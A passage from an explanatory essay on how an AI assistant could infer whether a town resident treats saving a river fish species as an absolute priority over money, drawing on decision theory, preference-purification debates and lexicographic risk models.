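People seem to experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney choices. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

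But Flanigan and Si warn that people may overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding. For a resident under S, "undecided" could become another shortcut. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment that charged participants for deferring. They faced 75 choices between lotteries, knowing that the experimenters would draw one choice at random and play it for real money. If they had deferred that choice, they lost €0.50 or £0.50. A similar fee in the river survey would penalize people who are truly torn, and might push them back into giving arbitrary answers.

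The assistant can instead look at where the undecided answers fall. If a resident is really undecided about money, those answers should cluster around one range of prices. If they also answer "undecided" on the reading checks, where both plans keep the fish, they are probably using the "undecided" button to avoid reading.

### Four checks on the learner

**Random questions.** The assistant can draw about five of every 20 questions at random from the kinds of plan the town might adopt, and record its prediction before asking each one. If it is 95% sure of each answer and that confidence is justified, it will get two or more of the five wrong only 2% of the time. But a model that is wrong 30% of the time would also get two or more wrong in fewer than half of cases, so five questions will often fail to expose it. Combining results from many residents makes the check much more powerful. With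 100 residents, the assistant should expect about 25 wrong predictions out of 500, whereas the model that is wrong 30% of the time would make about 150.

The assistant should repeat a few important questions with the plans on swapped sides and the lines in a different order. In the car survey, about one repeated answer in ten differed, so a single change means little, but several changes in the same direction mean more.

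If the assistant compares only one hurried session with one later relaxed session, it can't tell whether answers changed because the time pressure was removed or because time had passed. Repeating some of the original questions under time pressure after the relaxed session can separate these two effects.

A learner can consider the possibility that none of its models fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for robots. In its example, a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of possible goals doesn't include closeness to the table. The robot uses a parameter like α to estimate how consistently the person is pursuing each goal on the list. If consistency is low for every goal, the list is probably missing the person's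 actual goal.

The assistant can do something similar by adding a "none of these" explanation that gives every answer a probability of 50%. Suppose this explanation starts out as probable as the best of the other models, which assumes that 5% of answers are mistakes. If that model gets 4 out of 20 answers wrong, it is still about 3 times as probable as "none of these". If it gets 5 wrong, "none of these" is more than 6 times as probable as the model.

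| Check | Pattern | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | many wrong predictions about one kind of plan | a missing explanation or consideration |
| Repeats | changes in both directions, mostly near one price | forced answers that hide indecision |
| Repeats | later answers favor the fish more and more | shifting preferences or fatigue |
| Hurried again | keeps the fish at $1,000, takes it when relaxed, keeps the fish again | a model that leaves out the effect of haste |
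| Hurried again | keeps the fish at first, then takes the money in both later sessions | a lasting change, such as a new preference or a habit of reading the saving |
| None fits | "none of these" leads, but repeated answers match | a consistent way of deciding that is not on the list |
| None fits | "none of these" leads, and repeated answers often differ | carelessness, widespread indecision or shifting preferences |

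Using these checks together is a proposal. If "none of these" leads, the assistant should record the case as unresolved and ask the resident to explain their choices in their own words, rather than use the model that fits least badly.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a learner can also mistake a misfit for slight noise when an explanation on its list happens to account for the answers. Suppose a resident cares only about keeping the local fishing club open, and every plan offered that loses the fish also closes the club. L will fit all their answers, and "none of these" will never become the most probable explanation. To discover the mistake, the assistant would have to offer a plan that loses the fish but pays to restock the river so the club can stay open.

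## When to model a surviving priority as lexicographic

Suppose a resident chose to keep the fish at every price they found believable, with no time limit, and could say each time how much money they had turned down. They gave the same answers when questions were repeated, and the assistant predicted their answers to random questions well. The assistant still has to decide whether to record L, which would rule out every plan that gives up the fish to save money, however much a later plan might save.

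### Why relaxed answers should outrank hurried ones

This resident also kept the fish when hurried, so the hurried and unhurried answers lead to the same conclusion. The choice between them matters for a resident under S, who keeps the fish at $500 with ten seconds to answer but takes the money with no time limit.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to handle such conflicts. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as a default or the wording of the options. A person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never, under any of the conditions that count, pick the second when the first is available. If every answer counts, a resident under S unambiguously chooses the fish at $200 but has no unambiguous choice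 at $500.

They suggest testing for an ancillary condition by asking whether it would change if someone else made the decision. The loss of the species would be the same for the resident whoever chose the plan. The ten-second limit would disappear if the assistant chose, because the assistant doesn't work under it, so the limit is a condition of choosing and not part of the outcome. The test is less clear for a resident who objects to taking part in the harm, since a loss they approved may feel very different from one the town imposed.

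To get an answer at $500, the assistant has to exclude some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misperceived the options, for instance by overlooking some or forgetting relevant facts. Their example is American visitors to the UK who step into the road after looking only left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors are willing to be hit. Similarly, a resident who never read the saving chose without knowing what plan B offered.

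An answer's authority depends on what the resident knew rather than how long they took, so the recall check does more to establish it than removing the time limit does.

An answer can pass the check and still be a poor one. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of finding choices to exclude, using more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Checking whether people had understood the problem gave good grounds for excluding choices, but it missed many that were objectively poor. Asking people how confident they felt was less reliable, because low confidence often meant that the options were nearly equal or that the person feared bad luck. The assistant should therefore keep a refusal even if the resident says they were unsure about it.

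Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish mistakes from improvable choices. A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information and aims, but perfect powers of calculation, would choose differently. Looking only at the fish may be worthwhile for a busy resident, and if so, it is not a mistake. But the assistant can compare thousands of plans with almost no effort, so it has no reason to copy the shortcut.

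Asking the resident which of their answers should count wouldn't settle the question. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is just another choice, made under conditions of its own, and that justifying it would take a further choice, with no logical place to stop. Picking the relaxed answer while relaxed doesn't show that relaxed answers deserve priority.

Baron's view of values offers a reason that avoids this circularity. Baron and Leshner treat values, unlike mere desires, as standards that people endorse on reflection and use to judge outcomes. On this view, someone who hasn't considered the money hasn't yet judged the trade. People form values by thinking, much as they form concepts. They can do this badly, but relaxed conditions give them a better chance of doing it well.

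People sometimes side with their considered standards. In Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), *When Choices Are Mistakes*, participants said which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. Many revised their choices after seeing where they had broken those rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and found that this held for only two of the six rules. For the other four, people were not clearly more willing to revise than they were for deliberately unreasonable rules. One of the two was transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. Under the other, removing an option the person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice, and a new experiment with 451 people confirmed that result. So people don't correct every inconsistency they are shown, and lotteries may be a poor guide to how they would treat a conflict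 about fish.

### Whether a preference lies beneath the answers

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the idea that removing errors uncovers a person's true preferences. They argue that it treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent.

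Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. They think the display might still affect him. He could know everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still be unable to rank one above the other by reasoning. If he then follows his inclination toward whichever is at the front, he breaks no principle of good reasoning.

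A river resident could be in the same position at $600. Ample time and clear facts don't settle how much the species is worth to them. If they take the money when the question begins with the household budget and keep the fish when it begins with the river, there may be no error to correct. Infante and colleagues accept that it is fairly uncontroversial to call paying more a mistake when energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices. The reading check is similar, since both plans keep the fish and one saves $300 more, but a choice between fish and money is more like the cafeteria.

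One reply is that the assistant can respect choices without assuming that anything underlies them. Bernheim and Rangel take this position, treating informed choices as guidance because they are the person's own and accepting that the guidance is ambiguous where those choices conflict.

Another reply is to define a corrected preference by consistency. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that this lets us make sense of correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. But there may be several ways to make someone consistent, and consistency alone doesn't determine which to choose. A resident who says that nothing could justify risking the species, and then accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk for $200, could become consistent by withdrawing either answer.

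Infante and colleagues themselves allow a more modest aim, which they call regularization. A doctor who has only an unconscious patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey can reasonably fit a simple model to them without claiming that the patient had the model in mind. The assistant can do the same, and this is the most defensible way to understand its record. "L" would then mean that a strict order represents the resident's informed answers well enough for the town's decisions, not that the assistant has discovered a strict order in the resident's head.

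### When the questions change the value

Questioning may also create or weaken the value the assistant is trying to measure. Baron and Leshner mention earlier studies in which people rated their values differently after thinking about them. They suspect that some people had just reinterpreted vague phrases such as "environmental protection", which is less likely when every question describes a specific trade. Still, a resident may become more committed to the fish after defending them against twenty offers, or less committed after spending an hour thinking of counterexamples.

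The town could measure the effect by randomly assigning 200 residents to a short or a long series of questions and asking everyone the same final question a week later. Suppose 45 of the 100 residents in the short series refuse every believable sum, compared with 60 of the 100 in the long series. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the long series probably made some people firmer. The town couldn't tell which people, but it would have a good reason to ask fewer questions.

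If people form values by reflecting, some of them should change their minds when they reflect, so a changed answer is not always a distortion. The assistant can ask why the answer changed and check whether the new one lasts. Someone who says "I didn't know the fish live in two other rivers" has a good reason for changing an answer, unlike someone who says "I'd already said no so many times."

### What twenty refusals show

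Survival means that the assistant found no trade up to a certain price, at a certain level of risk and under certain conditions. Suppose the resident refuses 20 comparable offers, each of about $1,000 for the certain loss of the species. If they had a chance a of accepting any one offer, and the answers were independent, their chance of refusing all 20 would be (1 − a)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest acceptance rate that the refusals leave reasonably open:

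a = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So even if a resident refuses all 20 offers, the upper 95% confidence limit on their acceptance rate is about 14%, or one such offer in seven. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 refusals in a row. The true limit after 20 refusals is probably higher than 14%, because a resident who remembers their first answer and repeats it hasn't made 20 independent decisions.

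The limit also applies only to offers like the ones the assistant made, so it doesn't cover $8,000, a 1 in 100 risk or a plan that protects homes from flooding.

A single acceptance may be a mistake, so it doesn't necessarily reveal a trade-off. The assistant should therefore store the evidence separately from its conclusion. For example, it could record that the resident refused to accept the certain loss of the species to save $1,000 in all 20 untimed questions, and recalled the saving each time. That record will still be true if the assistant later changes its model.

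### A fourth explanation

Under explanation H, for high rate, the resident would give up the fish species for anything above $5,000 per household per year. Suppose L, S, C and H each start with a probability of 25%, and people answer wrongly 5% of the time. Asked under relaxed conditions, the resident keeps the species at $1,000. This answer is 95% likely under L and H and 5% likely under S and C, so L and H rise to 47.5% each, while S and C fall to 2.5% each.

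Asking again at $1,000 would practically eliminate S and C but leave L and H tied. The table shows how each kind of further evidence, taken on its own after the first refusal, would change the probabilities.

| Further evidence | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Refuses a believable $8,000 | 94.5% | 5.0% |
| Refuses $1,000 for a 10% chance of losing the species | 94.5% | 5.0% |
| Says that no amount would ever be enough | 64% | 32% |

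The $8,000 offer is the most direct test, but it works only if the resident believes the offer is real. A resident who doubts it may refuse under H as well as L.

Using a small risk keeps the amount of money offered believable. Under H, a resident who values risks in proportion would treat a 10% chance of a $5,000 loss as worth $500, so they should accept $1,000. But if 30% of residents under H treated a 10% risk as if it were 25%, $1,000 would be too little for them, and a refusal would raise the probability of L to only 74%. A tolerance creates the opposite problem for very small risks, because even a resident with a strict priority may treat them as zero and accept the money.

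The last row assumes that 80% of residents under L would say "no amount", compared with 40% of everyone else. Those percentages are guesses. In Baron and Leshner's interviews, people often called a value absolute and could then name an exception to it, which is a good reason not to set the percentages much further apart. Residents' stated reasons are more useful for finding out what kind of priority they have. Someone who says "we have no right to wipe out a species" is describing a rule about acts, while someone who says "I want as many species as possible to survive" is ranking outcomes.

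This evidence doesn't rule out a rate of $50,000, and no finite set of answers can rule out every rate, as the earlier comparison of the two models showed. The final probability of L therefore depends partly on the probability the assistant initially gave to very high rates. It can base that initial probability on how other residents respond to offers. If most people who refuse $1,000 accept some larger offer that they believe is real, H should start with a high probability.

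For most decisions, though, the assistant doesn't need to choose between L and H. The town's budget limits the saving from an ordinary river plan to $2,000, and the resident would refuse that amount under either explanation. After the first refusal, the assistant can be 95% sure that the resident would turn down a plan that loses the fish and saves $1,500. The choice between L and H matters when a power company offers $8,000, or when a plan adds only a small risk.

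### How sure the assistant needs to be

Consider an offer of $8,000 for the certain loss of the species, which the resident would refuse under L and accept under the other three explanations. Let p be the probability of L. If the assistant treats the priority as strict, it makes a wrongful refusal with probability 1 − p. If it accepts the plan, it makes a wrongful trade with probability p. Suppose a wrongful trade is k times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Treating the priority as strict has the lower expected cost when

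1 − p < kp, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

| How many times worse a wrongful trade is (k) | Treat the priority as strict when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

With L at 47.5%, the assistant should treat the priority as strict if k is above about 1.1. Most people would probably set k well above that, because the loss of a species is permanent, while the town can often reconsider a plan it has turned down. The assistant would then refuse the $8,000 on this resident's behalf, even though L is slightly less likely than not.

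But k depends on the offer. If H is true, refusing $5,100 costs the resident $100, while refusing $15,000 costs them $10,000. If the town treats a wrongful trade as a $50,000 loss, k is 500 for the smaller offer and 5 for the larger one, so the probability of L needed to justify a strict priority rises from 0.2% to 17%. The assistant should therefore record the probability of L, rather than only the word "strict", so that it can apply the rule separately to each plan.

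Residents' answers can't determine the $50,000 figure, so someone has to choose it. It measures how much effort and money the town will spend to avoid overriding a person's deepest commitments. The town should make that judgment openly rather than leave it to whoever writes the software.

### When one loss is infinite

A resident might object that $50,000 is absurd because no sum could make up for the loss. If we take this literally, k is infinite and 1/(1 + k) is zero. Any nonzero probability of L is then enough to decide the choice.

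Suppose another resident takes the money in all 20 relaxed questions. With a 5% error rate, and with L and C equally likely at the start, the probability of L falls below 1 in 10 trillion trillion but never reaches zero, so the assistant would still have to refuse every such trade on this resident's behalf. And if there is any chance that a neighbor objects absolutely to flood risk, a plan that keeps the fish but leaves homes at risk also has an infinite expected loss, so the rule gives no answer.

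One solution is to ignore L when its probability is at or below a cutoff such as 1%. This deals with the resident who always takes the money, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and applying it to many residents would miss some real priorities. Among 1,000 residents who each have a 1% chance of holding a strict priority, the assistant would ignore the priorities of about ten who do hold one.

Another option is to scale the explanations so that the worst mistake under each counts the same. This sets k at about 1 for the largest mistakes and stops either side from dominating. But it assumes that selling what someone would never sell is no worse than missing a good bargain, which is the point in dispute.

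The assistant could instead choose the plan with the lowest chance of a wrongful trade and consider money only to break ties. But this would reproduce the original problem, because the tiniest difference in that chance would still determine the choice, however much money was at stake.

Keeping k finite is the best of these options. Because k measures how bad the assistant's mistakes are, a finite value doesn't imply that the resident would trade the species for money. A resident can consistently believe that no amount of money would make up for an extinction and accept that the town can't eliminate the chance of misreading people. People can still dispute any finite k, but the assistant can make the choice of k matter less by asking the resident about the actual plan.

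### What a strict priority requires under risk

So far, the resident has mostly considered the certain loss of the species, but real plans change the species' chances of survival. Economists use the continuity axiom to describe how L and H differ under risk. Given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, the axiom holds if some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for sure.

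For the river, suppose the good outcome is keeping the fish and saving $2,000, the middling one is keeping the fish and saving nothing, and the bad one is losing the fish and saving nothing. The resident chooses between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the good and bad ones. Under H, they are indifferent when the gamble has a 2 in 7 chance of losing the fish, because 5/7 × $2,000 equals 2/7 × $5,000. With a rate of $1 million, they are indifferent at a risk of about 1 in 500. Every finite rate has such a point, but L without a tolerance has none, because the resident prefers the gamble if it is certain to keep the fish and rejects it at any risk of losing them.

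*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explores what follows from dropping the continuity axiom. It builds on Hausner's 1954 proof that if preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by mixing both options with the same third possibility, a person can still rank gambles by expected value. Each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one, though, and the person compares the lists in order, starting with the first number. Violating continuity is therefore not a sign of confusion. The experiments on whether people regard broken rules as mistakes did not include continuity, so they don't show whether residents would want to obey it.

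Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom they call Safety First, which describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They prove that two numbers are then enough to represent the person's preferences. The person first compares gambles by their probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and by expected benefit only if those probabilities are equal.

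They also apply the idea to Markov decision processes, a standard model for making a series of decisions. In their example, an agent moves around a small map where some places carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward. For the river, the assistant would compare different series of annual plans by the chance that the fish survive the whole series, and consider savings only when those chances are equal.

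Few residents are likely to want this. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so money would hardly ever count. As in the earlier example, each household would have to give up $5,000 for a 0.1-point difference in the fish's chance of survival. Ecologists' estimates could easily be off by more than that, so their errors would often decide the town's policy. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

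A resident can accept this consequence, but the assistant shouldn't infer that they do from their refusal to accept a guaranteed loss. The assistant can also ask whether they would pay to reduce the risk. Someone who puts the survival of the fish above money should be willing to pay $50 a year to cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, if they can afford it. A resident who refuses to sell the fish for $2,000 but won't pay $50 to protect them is more likely to have a rule against selling than a lexicographic priority.

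### Five ways to record the result

The assistant can record a strict order, a strict order with a tolerance, a high finite rate, a limit on permitted actions, or continued uncertainty with a duty to ask. The first four can lead to four different decisions. Suppose the town has these plans:

| Plan | Chance of losing the species | Saving per household | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0% | $0 | a strict order |
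| X | 1.4% | $300 | a strict order with a tolerance of 0.5 points |
| Y | 4% | $900 | a limit of 5% on the risk |
| Z | 20% | $2,000 | a rate of $5,000 |

**A strict order** ranks W first because it has the lowest risk. This model fits a resident who won't accept even the smallest risk to the fish for any believable saving, would pay to make the fish safer, and stands by those answers after seeing a case like the $5,000 one above. Refusing to sell the species outright is not enough to justify the model.

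**A tolerance** keeps every plan within 0.5 points of the safest one and then picks the one with the largest saving, here X. It fits a resident who accepts the same small risk whether the saving is $200 or $2,000. But adding a plan that isn't chosen can still change the result. Suppose the town adds a plan with a 0.8% risk that costs each household an extra $100. The cutoff falls from 1.5% to 1.3%, which excludes X and makes W the choice. This breaks the rule about unchosen options, one of the two rules that people in the experiments were willing to correct their choices to follow, so the assistant should show the resident such a case before relying on a tolerance.

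Small risks also accumulate. If the town used up 0.4 points of tolerance every year for ten years, the fish would face roughly an extra 4% chance of extinction. The assistant would need to keep a running total, so each decision would depend on earlier ones. The sequential model of Shakerinava and colleagues rules this out because it assumes that past events don't affect how a person ranks future ones.

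**A high finite rate** subtracts $5,000 times the risk from each saving, which leaves Z at $1,000, Y at $700, X at $230 and W at −$50. This model fits a resident who accepts more risk for more money or names a price they would take. Any rate above $75,000 would lead to W, as a strict order does. If the answers show only that the rate is at least $5,000, the assistant should record that figure as a minimum, because the resident's actual rate may be higher.

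**A limit on permitted actions** rules out some plans and leaves the rest to be compared in the ordinary way. The limit can be a maximum risk, as in the table, or a ban on a kind of act. A ban fits the resident who won't sell the fish but won't pay to protect them, or who would let the town stop funding a hatchery but not let it drain the river. An ordering of outcomes can't represent this difference between acts when both have the same effect on the fish.

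A risk limit needs careful wording. If the 5% limit applied to the average risk, the town could raise its average saving by drawing lots, with a 1 in 16 chance of plan Z and a 15 in 16 chance of Y. The average risk would be exactly 5% and the average saving would rise from $900 to $969, but a resident who wanted a 5% limit would probably not want a lottery that might pick a 20% risk. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints on averages may need to choose at random, but that their lexicographic model always has a best policy that doesn't choose at random, provided that later results count for less than earlier ones.

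Under **continued uncertainty**, the assistant keeps the probabilities of all the explanations and consults the resident when the explanations lead to different choices. This approach fits when L and H are tied, when answers changed during the questioning, or when "none of these" is the most probable explanation. It also suits many residents whose priority has survived every test, because the assistant can follow that priority within the tested range and ask about plans outside it.

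Asking can greatly reduce the expected loss from a wrong decision. For the $8,000 offer, L is at 47.5% and a wrongful trade is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the assistant refuses without asking, its expected loss is 0.525 wrongful refusals. If it asks the resident about this plan and follows the answer, which is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.12. For a $1,500 plan that loses the fish, the assistant is already 95% sure the resident would refuse, so another question would help much less.

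Without limits, a duty to ask will become repeated pressure that wears people down. The assistant should ask once about a new plan, check that the resident has understood it, and accept the answer. If it can't reach the resident before the town has to decide, it should use the rule for k, and prefer a delay or a reversible plan if there is one. It shouldn't repeat an offer the resident has refused unless the facts have changed, for example because biologists have found the same species in another river.
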